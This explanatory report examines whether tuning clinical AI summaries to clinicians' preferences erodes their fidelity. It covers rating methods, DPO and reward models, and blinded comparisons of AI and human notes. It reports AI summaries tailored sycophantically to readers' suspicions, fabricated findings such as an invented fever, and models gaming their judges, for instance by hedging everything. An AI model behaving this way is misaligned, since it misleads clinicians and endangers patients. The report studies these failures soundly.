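# Does tuning clinical AI summaries to clinicians' preferences make them less faithful?

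## How clinical AI summaries are written, rated and tuned

Clinical AI summaries are short, AI-written accounts of a patient's visit or medical record. The most common kind is the visit note, which software called an ambient scribe drafts from a recording of the consultation. Other products write discharge summaries, which describe a hospital stay for whoever treats the patient next, and chart summaries, which condense a long record for a clinician who has no time to read it all. Developers improve these products partly by collecting clinicians' ratings, asking them to choose between drafts, and studying their corrections. But clinicians may like a draft that leaves out something important or sounds more certain than the doctor was. If enough of them do, tuning the software to their preferences could make its summaries less faithful to what happened.

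The software is now common in American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates, from a national survey run from April to October 2025, that 73% of hospitals used ambient documentation, 34% used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients, and 26% used it to summarize charts when patients moved between care settings. A hospital can report using a scribe when only some of its clinicians do, and the shares among individual physicians are much lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), run in January and February, 28% of respondents used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 28% used it to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. Doximity, an online network for physicians that also offers them an AI scribe, reported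 in its own survey that 29% used ambient listening or scribes. Use was lower in Britain, where 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners surveyed in August 2025 for *Ambient AI in primary care* used a scribe.

### From the consultation to the signed note

Suppose a 67-year-old woman sees her doctor about a cough. The doctor tells her that software will record the visit, then starts an app on a phone. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript and labels who said what. This step introduces errors. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* (Oberst, Liang and Lipton), an undated white paper from the scribe company Abridge, reports a word error rate of 12.7% on one internal set of medical conversations, or roughly one wrong, missing or extra word for every eight spoken. The system did better on medical terms, capturing 97% of them.

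A language model then receives the transcript and written instructions, known as a prompt. *FactsR* (Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the scribe company Corti, gives a minimal example of a prompt for a four-part note: what the patient reports, what the examination and tests show, what the doctor thinks is wrong, and what happens next. The model writes a draft in that format, usually after the visit.

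The doctor reads the draft, changes whatever seems wrong or badly put, and signs it. The doctor's main advantage in checking the draft is having been present at the visit. Some products also help with the checking. Abridge's, for example, lets a clinician highlight a sentence of the draft and see the passage of the transcript behind it. The signed note enters the patient's record, where other clinicians will rely on it and it serves as a legal document.

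To draft a discharge summary, the model works from days of nursing notes, scan reports and test results, and probably no single person witnessed everything they describe. The hospital team can check the draft against what it knows, but the family doctor who receives it may never have seen any of those documents, so an error the team misses will look like a fact. Errors in chart summaries are even more likely to go unnoticed, because clinicians usually ask for these summaries to avoid reading the chart.

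### What it means for a summary to be faithful

A summary's source is the transcript or record the model worked from. Fidelity means that the summary contains no invented information, leaves out nothing important, and expresses the same degree of certainty as the source.

In the invented consultation, the woman says she has been coughing for five days and stopped taking apixaban, a blood thinner, two weeks ago. The doctor says, "Possible pneumonia, cannot exclude embolism." An embolism here is a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. That conversation might produce four drafts.

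| Draft | Departure from the source |
|---|---|
| Cough for 5 days. Stopped apixaban 2 weeks ago. Possible pneumonia, cannot exclude embolism. | None |
| Cough for 5 days. Possible pneumonia, cannot exclude embolism. | Omission: the stopped drug is missing |
| Cough and fever for 5 days. Stopped apixaban 2 weeks ago. Possible pneumonia, cannot exclude embolism. | Fabrication: nobody mentioned a fever |
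| Cough for 5 days. Stopped apixaban 2 weeks ago. Pneumonia; embolism unlikely. | Overstated certainty: the doctor had ruled nothing out |

Each error could change her care. Stopping a blood thinner makes a clot more likely, so a colleague who reads the second draft has less reason to order a scan. The fever in the third draft points toward pneumonia and away from a clot. The fourth draft turns the doctor's hedges, "possible" and "cannot exclude", into a near-diagnosis. All four drafts read well, and someone who has not seen the transcript cannot tell which one is right.

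A statement can also be true without being faithful to the source, because doctors write down things they notice but never say aloud. Hansen and colleagues used a language model to match each statement in the notes from 57 mock consultations to the transcript. The share of statements with a match, which they called "groundedness", was 97.1% for a standard scribe's notes and 92.2% for notes that physicians had written themselves. Some statements went unmatched because the matching model made mistakes, but others came from the physicians' own knowledge. The same scribe captured only about 80% of the content of the physicians' notes, even after an adjustment for content that the transcript did not support. A summary can therefore be faithful to the transcript and still omit a good deal of what a doctor would have recorded.

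### What clinicians' reactions can reveal

A preference signal is any record of what users like that can be used to steer a model. The simplest is a score, such as the one to five stars that Abridge's users can give each note. Oberst and colleagues reported an average of 4.3 stars for English-language visits over three months. Star ratings are easy to collect in numbers large enough to compare languages or specialties, but you can't tell from a three-star rating whether the note had a wrong dose or just too many bullet points.

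Researchers often use a more detailed score, the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, name it among the standard tools for judging scribes' notes. Reviewers rate from 1 to 5 how far a note is:

- up to date
- accurate
- thorough
- useful
- organized
- comprehensible
- succinct
- synthesized, meaning that it shows an understanding of the patient's condition and a plan
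- internally consistent

The total runs from 9 to 45, and two reviewers may score the same note differently. The accuracy and thoroughness items are the most relevant to fabrication and omission, but no item specifically measures whether the note keeps the doctor's degree of doubt. Because the items are added together, a draft that loses a point on thoroughness for omitting the apixaban can regain it by being more succinct. A reviewer who rates accuracy without opening the transcript can only judge whether the note is plausible.

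One problem with scores is that some people give everything a five. Asking raters to choose between two drafts avoids this. Before releasing a new model, Abridge shows licensed clinicians a note from the current system beside one from the candidate, without revealing which is which. Their choices clearly show which system they prefer, but not why, and can't reveal an omission if both notes leave out the same drug.

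Edits are far more specific, since they show the exact words that a clinician would not sign. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, sorted clinicians' clinical changes into five types: correcting a factual error, restoring an omission, condensing, adjusting how specific a statement is, and adjusting how confident it is. Other edits change only format or style, and many of those reflect one clinician's habits. Still others add information that the model could not have had, such as a test result that arrived after the visit. More than 45% of the edited notes in their sample contained at least one edit without support in the source. Unchanged sentences are the hardest to interpret, because the clinician may have checked them or only skimmed them.

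Written comments can explain what an edit leaves unclear, but few clinicians write them. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, examined 50,123 visits in which physicians at a large US hospital system used Abridge's scribe. Only 0.93% of the visits had written feedback. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never left a comment, while one left 151. Medication errors were the largest group among the safety-related comments. Comments like these are useful for discovering kinds of failure but are poor evidence of how often failures happen because, as Dai and colleagues point out, a physician can fix an error without reporting it.

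Vendors also often monitor their products through use rates, because they cannot see a hospital's workflow data (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026, *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*). Steady use suggests that clinicians find a product worthwhile overall, but their reasons may have little to do with accuracy. For *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 physicians who had taken part in a trial of the scribe DAX Copilot at Stanford. All 16 comments about mental effort were positive, and one physician said, "I don't know if it saved time, but it saved anxiety." Yet 28 of the 33 comments about accuracy were negative.

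Those interviews also show that feedback can be hard to act on. Of 18 comments about length, 15 were negative, with complaints that the history section was too wordy, while 16 of 21 comments about completeness were negative, with complaints about missing subtleties. A developer who shortens the history to address the complaints about length may leave out more of those subtleties.

### How developers turn reactions into a different model

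The quickest way to change an AI scribe's notes is to change its prompt, which leaves the model itself the same. The developer reads the feedback and rewrites the instructions, perhaps adding "keep the history short" or an example of a note that clinicians liked. Hansen and colleagues found that good clinical notes often needed prompts of more than 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and that small changes to prompts that long could have unintended effects elsewhere in the note. For example, an instruction to be brief might shorten the social history, as intended, but also remove the mention of a stopped drug.

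The other methods alter the model's weights, its internal numerical settings. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model many sources, each paired with a note to imitate, and training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce that note, token by token. Clinicians' edited notes are an obvious choice for the examples, but the model learns to imitate everything in them. If the woman's doctor adds "oxygen saturation 91%" from a reading that nobody spoke aloud, the model cannot derive that number from the transcript. From many such examples, it can instead learn that notes about coughs tend to include an oxygen reading.

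Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of drafts from the same source, where a clinician preferred one draft to the other. The clinician may have compared two drafts side by side, or edited a draft, in which case the edited version counts as preferred and the original as rejected. Training makes the preferred draft more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures the change in both against a frozen copy of the original model, which limits how far the new model drifts from the original. The calculation doesn't separately check either draft against the source. If clinicians tend to choose "Pneumonia; embolism unlikely" because it is crisper, DPO will make the model more likely to write that way.

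In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores instead of example notes. It writes several drafts from the same transcript, a judge scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of draft more likely. This repeats many thousands of times, which is too many notes for clinicians to score, so the judge is usually another model. It may be a model trained to predict clinicians' choices, or it may be an LLM judge, which is a general language model given a list of criteria. Hansen and colleagues describe LLM judges as better than older automatic measures, which mostly count shared words and can give a high score to a sentence that reverses the meaning of the original. They also warn that a judge's criteria may not fit the task. A poor fit matters a great deal in reinforcement learning because the model will pick up whatever habits raise its score, including ones the developer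 never intended.

Preference training here means supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning on examples or scores that reflect what users like. None of these methods has to make summaries less faithful. Developers can fine-tune on notes that experts have checked line by line, or give a judge model the transcript and have it penalize every unsupported claim. Fidelity depends heavily on whether the people or models supplying the examples or scores looked at the source.

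### What vendors have disclosed

A few companies make these choices for many clinicians. Among US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, 62.6% had adopted a scribe or were installing one by June 2025, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). Three products, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor, accounted for more than 80% of those installations. A new version of any of them can change the wording of notes across many hospitals at once. Several of the Stanford physicians noticed that DAX Copilot's drafts became more formal after an update, and they liked the change. Users cannot tell from the drafts whether such a shift came from a new prompt, new training or a different underlying model.

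Abridge has published more than enough detail to show that feedback matters to its development. Oberst and colleagues describe the side-by-side trials, star ratings, comments and edits, and call the edits "a rich signal for modeling purposes". They do not say whether the company trains on edited notes, trains on pairs of drafts, or uses edits mainly to measure progress. Jeong and colleagues, several of whom work at Abridge, used edits from 30,000 real visits to classify what clinicians change, but ran their training experiments on partly simulated edits to hospital summaries, using small, openly available models. Their results show what training on edits can do, but not how Abridge trains its own product. Healthcare Brew, a trade news outlet, has reported that the company plans to fine-tune Nvidia's open Nemotron models on its own de-identified data.

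Biro and colleagues, two of whom work for the scribe company Suki, write that transparency "varies widely across developers" and that vendors often disclose only part of what they know about their training data. They advise hospitals to track which version they are running and to retest after updates, but acknowledge that most US health care organizations may lack the means to do so. If a hospital's notes become shorter or more confidently worded, it may have no way to find out whether clinicians' feedback was the cause.

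## Three views on whether preference and fidelity conflict

There are three broad views on whether tuning summaries to clinicians' preferences makes them less faithful. According to the erosion view, it does, because clinicians reward clarity but can't penalize omissions they don't see. According to the expertise view, clinicians want accurate notes that record their doubts, so tuning to their preferences should make summaries better. According to the measurement view, nobody knows yet, because published error rates depend too heavily on how researchers count errors.

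### The erosion view

Clinicians who rate a draft about the woman with the cough can immediately see whether it is short and well organized. Unless they check the transcript, they may never notice that the draft leaves out the stopped apixaban or that "embolism unlikely" sounds more certain than the doctor was. Every rater therefore rewards a clear draft, but only those who check the transcript mark it down for an omission.

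This may produce only a slight lean toward the clearer draft, but training can magnify a slight lean. The standard account of how this happens starts with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices into scores. It assigns each draft a number called a reward, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing draft A over draft B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

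If the rewards are equal, the chance that raters choose A is 50%. If they choose A 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap between the rewards must be the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

Training then tries to raise the average reward of the model's drafts, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, state the best possible solution to this trade-off:

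new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication you rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. A large β (beta) means a weak penalty, which lets training move the model far from where it started. Papers on DPO often use β for the strength of the penalty, which reverses its meaning. The same solution applies to DPO and to the usual form of reinforcement learning from human preferences.

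Suppose that the doctor expressed doubt, that 30% of the model's drafts drop the hedge, and that raters favor those unhedged drafts 60 to 40. The odds of an unhedged draft start at 30 to 70, and training multiplies them by 1.5 once for each unit of β. At β = 5, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.6 to 228 to 70, so 76% of drafts drop the hedge. The last column of the table shows the result if raters instead favor the hedged drafts by the same margin.

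| β | Unhedged share if raters favor unhedged drafts 60 to 40 | Unhedged share if raters favor hedged drafts 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | Under 1% |

In the middle column, 40% of raters wanted the hedge, but at β = 10 only 4% of drafts keep it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a 2026 study of an overused turn of phrase in research papers, suggests that training can have the same effect on style, turning a slight preference among raters into a strong habit.

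The example rests on three assumptions: only hedging affects the raters' choices, so every unhedged draft has the same reward; the training software uses the exact 60 to 40 split; and training reaches the mathematical optimum. Dandapanthula and colleagues themselves call the last assumption a simplification. The values of β are illustrative, not settings from any product. In practice, drafts differ in many ways, and training could make unhedged drafts rarer if raters noticed and strongly disliked some other fault that tends to accompany missing hedges.

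The arithmetic also applies to faults that are rare at first. If 1% of drafts have a fault that raters favor 60 to 40, about half will have it once β passes 11. A developer who checked a few dozen of the original model's drafts might never have seen it. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which an automated judge overrates a rare kind of bad output. The judge's average error is tiny, so it looks accurate on typical drafts, but enough training to maximize its scores makes the bad output dominate.

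### Do raters and reward models really lean this way?

The early evidence comes from outside medicine. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), asked one group of crowdworkers to rate news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from 1 to 5, and another group to mark ten kinds of error in the same texts. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less.

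In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively, then compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful marking of a subset. The crowdworkers missed factual errors and misstatements of the source, and missed more of them in assertive text. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), although the researchers note that good answers may sound more assertive. Physicians rating notes in their own specialty may be less likely to be misled than crowdworkers, but they probably also have less time.

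*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examines hedges in four datasets that developers had used to train a reward model, which is a model that predicts which text people will prefer. One of the datasets consisted of summaries. Annotators chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. They also chose text with words expressing confidence slightly less often than plain text.

The reward model favored plain statements over hedged ones much more strongly than the annotators did, with average scores of 4.03 and −1.86. If those scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large means a more than 99% chance of the plain statement being preferred. The test was artificial, however, because it scored bare phrases such as "I think it's" as answers to questions about capital cities. In another experiment in the same paper, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as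 on emphatically confident ones. So if a summary drops "possible" from a diagnosis, the reader is likely to take the diagnosis as settled.

Newer reward models also favor confident answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found this bias in every reward model it tested. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to quiz and mathematics questions. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Removing a single direction from each model's internal representation of the text reduced the bias and left average accuracy on a general benchmark unchanged at 70.1%. The bias therefore seems fixable if developers look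 for it.

These hedges expressed a model's own uncertainty about a question with a known answer. In a clinical summary, the doubt is usually the doctor's, so "possible pneumonia" is the correct wording. A reward model that penalizes any expression of doubt would penalize accurate summaries. One that is given the transcript might not penalize hedges that match it, but Fein and colleagues did not test this.

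Some of the bias comes from reward models, the software that stands in for human raters, and not from people's tastes, which complicates the erosion view. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36). The reward models often favored vague answers where people did not. Replacing human raters with a reward model can therefore create a conflict between preference and fidelity that the raters' own preferences would not have caused.

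Training can even push toward too much hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes an image-captioning system trained with a judge that compared individual claims. The system could raise its score by hedging everything, so the developers cut the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond an allowance. Training can also push length in either direction. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favored long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that bias, overcorrected and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. A scribe company that used one of the newer models as a judge might get shorter notes whether or not clinicians wanted them.

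The most direct test of the erosion view outside medicine used summaries of Reddit posts. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) compared models trained on people's overall preferences with versions without that training. The trained versions of three models scored 11.8, 8.1 and 1.2 points lower on AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether the source supports a summary.

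They also tried DPO on pairs of summaries ranked by automatic fact-checking measures. Those models scored higher than the untrained versions. However, when ChatGPT judged overall quality, it chose their summaries over those of the models trained on human preferences only about 40% of the time. Its explanations suggested that it chose summaries with more detail, whereas the more factual models had avoided errors partly by leaving details out. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff in a Reddit summary, but in a clinical note the missing detail could be a drug such as apixaban.

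Omission is not inevitable, though. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) describes training clinical summarizers with DPO on pairs of summaries matched for coverage, using an automated check of each claim to choose the preferred summary. The resulting summaries contained less unsupported content without making fewer claims. The erosion view is therefore weak as an argument against preference training in general and strongest as an argument about what the preferences reflect.

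### When every sentence is accurate

Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued in JAMA in January 2024 that an accurate summary can still mislead by what it emphasizes. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* reports that Goodman asked ChatGPT-4 to summarize a small sample of de-identified clinical documents. Identical prompts and documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and stressed different parts of the patient's history. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also changed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia.

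Two summaries of the visit about the cough could contain every fact and every hedge but put them in a different order. One begins, "Stopped apixaban 2 weeks ago; cannot exclude embolism", and ends with possible pneumonia. The other begins with possible pneumonia and ends with the apixaban. Both are faithful by the definition used so far, but a busy colleague might order a scan after reading the first and antibiotics after reading the second.

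Goodman and colleagues called the tendency to tailor a summary to the reader's expectations "sycophancy". McDonald (2024), in *Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations*, quotes their warning that such summaries could emphasize "facts that comport with clinicians' preexisting suspicions". Goodman and colleagues also described a small error with the same effect, in which ChatGPT added "fever" to its summary of an X-ray report that mentioned only chills and a dry cough, making pneumonia look more likely. They called for standards that include stress tests for both problems, and for clinical testing before such tools become widely available.

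The JAMA article is an opinion piece with a few demonstrations and is not about preference training, but it offers one of the better arguments for the erosion view. If clinicians give higher ratings to summaries that agree with what they already suspect, training on those ratings will reward agreement, and a check for omissions, fabrications and lost hedges could still pass every summary.

### The expertise view

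Unlike crowdworkers, clinicians know which details can change treatment, may have to act on the note at the next visit, and are responsible for what it says. A doctor who has just told a patient that an embolism is possible will probably read "embolism unlikely" as a mistake, even if it sounds crisp.

Doctors also have reasons to want doubt stated in writing. A hedge can keep a colleague from settling on a diagnosis too early, show which test should come next, and offer some legal protection. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with final notes. They found that when clinicians reworded passages, they more often added hedges where there had been none than removed hedges entirely. If clinicians also favor hedges when choosing between drafts, the last column of the table above applies, and preference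 training will protect hedges.

Tuning to clinicians' preferences could also make summaries hedge too much. If the doctor was certain, adding a hedge to the note is as unfaithful as leaving one out when the doctor was unsure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) lists "excessive caution" among the possible faults of learned feedback, along with a preference for a reassuring style over well-supported decisions. It still recommends preference-based methods for teaching models how to express uncertainty, though fixed rules work better for tasks such as dose calculations. On the expertise view, developers need clinicians' judgment most when teaching models to express uncertainty.

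Leaving things out is also part of a clinician's job. A physician writing in Nautilus cites an analysis of 3 million clinical notes in which the median length grew by 60% between 2009 and 2018. The next doctor may never get to an important fact on the fourth page of a note. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider health care, distinguishes transcription, which requires fidelity to what people said, from deciding what a record can safely omit, which requires judgment.

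Clinicians notice when software lacks that judgment. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study based on simulated primary care records, raters agreed 91.9% of the time that a clinician's summary had no superfluous information, but only 40.5% of the time for an AI summary. The AI summaries did better at avoiding important omissions. Training a model to write more like the clinicians would presumably remove clutter, but it might also teach the model to omit what they omit. On the expertise view, most of those omissions should be harmless, but the ratings alone can't show whether they are.

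Deleting facts can sometimes make a note more faithful. Hansen and colleagues simulated a physician who deleted about six irrelevant facts per consultation before their software wrote the note. The share of the note's statements that they could match to the transcript rose from 92.2% to 94.6%. They chose which facts to delete by looking at the physician's finished note, so they assumed that the physician's judgment was right. Their measure also cannot show whether the physician left out an important fact.

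Defenders of this view can also argue that the draft matters less than the signed note. A short, clear draft may be easier to check than a long one, and the clinician can add whatever is missing. Many additions draw on information the model didn't have, and Jeong and colleagues stress that such additions are "not necessarily inaccurate". The signed note can therefore be better than any draft the model could have written. Jeong and colleagues also warn that some changes to a note's length or confidence may reflect one clinician's habits, which would be a poor basis for changing everyone else's drafts.

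The appeal to the signed note works less well for chart summaries, because their readers often haven't read the chart. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analyzes 147 comments from ten physicians on AI chart summaries. Most comments were positive. When the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than fabrication. One summary changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". The physicians noticed some omissions, which is evidence against the strongest form of the erosion view, but their comments can't show how many they overlooked.

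### The measurement view

The measurement view disputes an assumption behind much of the argument so far, that researchers can count omissions and fabrications reliably. Its first objection is that the two are counted in different units. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes, cites an earlier study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found fabrications in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences, which makes omissions look a little more than twice as common.

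But a transcript is usually much longer than a note. For a hypothetical visit with a 150-sentence transcript and a 20-sentence note, the same rates give about five omissions and 0.3 fabrications, a ratio of more than 17 to 1. If fabrications occur independently across sentences, about 26% of such notes will contain at least one. A vendor could therefore correctly report the same product's fabrication rate as 1.5% per sentence or 26% per note.

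Definitions vary as well. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of AI scribes, notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies. Experts who apply the same definition may still disagree about whether a missing fact matters. Results may not be comparable even when studies use the same questionnaire. In the largest product comparison cited in *One note in three*, 30 raters scored notes by 11 AI scribes below notes by humans on every part of a modified PDQI-9. *For the record* reports that AI notes score well for organization and thoroughness on instruments such as the PDQI-9 and that reviewers often prefer them. Both findings may be right, because the products, cases and versions of the questionnaire differed.

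Some ways of measuring faithfulness can suggest a conflict with preference where none exists. Physicians' own notes scored lower on groundedness than the standard scribe's, so a model trained to write like physicians might also score lower, even if everything it wrote was true. Hansen and colleagues distinguish groundedness from a hallucination rate, but a researcher who ignored the distinction could conclude that clinicians' preferences had made the model less truthful.

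Poor measurement can also hide a real conflict. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gave LLM judges the transcript with pairs of notes, one clean and one flawed, and measured how reliably they scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, reliability ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.50 is no better than chance. A study that relied on such a judge might find that clinicians preferred short notes with few errors, and miss that the notes were short because they left out important information. The measurement view is therefore a good reason to distrust confident claims on either side, but not a reason to assume that summaries are safe.

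In the Reddit experiment, training on human preferences lowered one of the three models' AlignScore by 8.1 points but raised its score on FactCC, a different measure of factual consistency, by 3.2. If Ye and colleagues had reported only FactCC for that model, its result would have looked like evidence against the erosion view. To measure the conflict in clinical summaries, researchers would need drafts from the same sources before and after preference training, clinicians' choices between them, and a separate check of each draft against its source for fabrications, omissions and changes in certainty.

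### Where the views part

Each view could be right about a different step. Clinicians might prefer faithful notes, a reward model trained on their choices might still score confident notes higher, and the developer's tests might not detect the difference. Existing comparisons of AI and human summaries have mixed results. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, the AI summaries that blinded reviewers rated higher also matched the facts in the chart more closely. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), blinded physicians rated AI and human summaries about equally overall, although the AI summaries contained more errors. The views differ on five questions that evidence could answer.

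| Question | Erosion view | Expertise view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do clinicians prefer when drafts differ in accuracy? | The clearer draft, unless the error is obvious | The more accurate draft | It depends on whether they checked the source |
| What do summaries omit? | Important facts that readers don't miss | Mostly details that nobody needs | It depends on who decides what is important |
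| What happens to hedges? | Raters favor drafts without them, so they disappear | Clinicians want them and put them back | Common rating scales barely register them |
| What does preference training do? | It magnifies a small lean toward clarity | It teaches the model clinical judgment | Nobody can tell without measuring preference and fidelity on the same drafts |
| What does review repair? | Little, because reviewers can't see what is missing | Most errors that matter | Edits reveal only the errors that reviewers caught |

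## What clinicians prefer when two summaries differ in accuracy

The expertise view and the erosion view differ on which summary clinicians will choose between an accurate one and one that reads better. The best evidence so far comes from blinded comparisons, in which clinicians judge AI and human summaries of the same case without knowing who wrote which. The results vary with the kind of summary, the product and the wording of the question.

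### More fabrications, but more often chosen

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), from the scribe company Suki, reports the result that looks worst for the expertise view. Suki's software wrote a note for each of 97 recorded outpatient visits in five specialties. A physician from the same specialty, who had never met the patient, wrote another note from the same recording and transcript. Two reviewers from that specialty then compared the notes, which were labeled only "Model 1" and "Model 2". They flagged fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, but preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's note 39% of the time.

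The preference is less certain than those percentages suggest. Reviewers chose the AI note 89 times and the physician's note 74 times, and another 26 comparisons seem to have been ties. If reviewers had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time. The evidence is probably even weaker than that, because only ten people made all the choices and each person's choices tend to be similar.

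Preferences also differed by specialty. Both reviewers in each of general medicine, orthopedics and cardiology tended to prefer the AI notes, while both in pediatrics and both in obstetrics and gynecology tended to prefer the physicians' notes. One obstetrics reviewer chose the physician's note in 88% of visits. Without the two obstetrics reviewers, the count would be 83 to 48 in favor of the AI notes, a split that coin tosses would produce less than 1% of the time. Dropping a specialty after seeing the results is not a fair test, but it shows that the near-even total combines strong preferences in opposite directions. One physician wrote all the comparison notes in each specialty, so the obstetrics result may reflect that physician's unusually good writing.

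Whatever the reviewers liked about the AI notes, it was not brevity. They scored each note from 1 to 5 on a modified PDQI-9, and these were the clearest differences:

| Item | Physicians' notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Organized | 4.01 | 4.19 |
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Internally consistent | 4.47 | 4.31 |
| Average of all items | 4.25 | 4.20 |

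The AI notes captured more of what happened, but they were also wordier, and reviewers marked them down heavily for that. A model tuned on the reviewers' choices might therefore become more thorough and more long-winded. It might also fabricate more, since a longer note has more room for error. Reviewers chose the AI notes more often but scored the physicians' notes slightly higher on average, so a developer could have tuned a model toward either kind of note, depending on whether it used the choices or the scores.

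Palm and colleagues do not report which note reviewers chose when only one of the two contained a fabrication, which would show whether reviewers tolerated fabrications. About 69% of the AI notes had no flagged fabrication, and reviewers preferred 47% of the AI notes. They could therefore have rejected the AI note every time it alone contained a fabrication and still produced the same totals.

The flagged statements behind the 20% figure for physicians may include both mistakes and inferences that one doctor would draw and another would call invented. They cannot include things the note writers saw in the room, because Palm and colleagues' writers, unlike the physicians in the Corti experiment, had only the recording, the transcript and a few details about the patient.

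### Eleven scribes against human note-takers

A study published in the Annals of Internal Medicine in April 2026 found nearly the opposite. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that researchers from the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardized primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists, and nurse care managers. Thirty blinded raters scored the notes on a ten-item, 50-point version of the PDQI-9. The human notes scored higher for all five visits and, according to The Hospitalist, in every domain, including accuracy and thoroughness.

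The gap was widest for a visit about low back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3. Poor sound may explain much of that difference. According to NEJM Clinician, the speakers had accents in two of the recordings and wore masks in one, and one recording was noisy. A news story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026) identifies the back pain visit as the noisy one. If background noise affected the scribes' speech recognition more than it affected human listeners, the low scores may reflect bad transcripts as much as bad summarizing.

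Palm and colleagues, by contrast, excluded recordings too poor to transcribe and tested one company's product rather than 11 products from undisclosed vendors. Their result may be closer to what a good scribe achieves in a quiet room, and the Annals result closer to what a buyer might get from an average product in difficult conditions.

The Annals raters favored the more accurate notes, which is consistent with the expertise view, but the human notes were better on every measure, so nobody had to choose between an accurate note and a well-organized one. The same raters also gave all the scores, and a rater who dislikes a note may mark it down on every item. The study is good evidence that clinicians notice when notes are poor, but it provides little evidence about how they would judge a polished note with one serious error.

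### Shorter summaries with more omissions

Research on discharge summaries comes closer to the erosion view's central trade-off. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 22 physicians compared AI and human summaries of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Two hospital physicians checked each summary for errors against the notes from the stay, then rated its overall quality and said whether they preferred the AI or human version. Two physicians from primary care or nursing facilities, representing the people who receive these summaries, also gave quality ratings and preferences.

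| Per account | Physicians | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Fabrications | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Comprehensiveness, out of 5 | 4.13 | 3.72 |
| Concision, out of 5 | 3.70 | 4.01 |
| Coherence, out of 5 | 4.01 | 4.16 |

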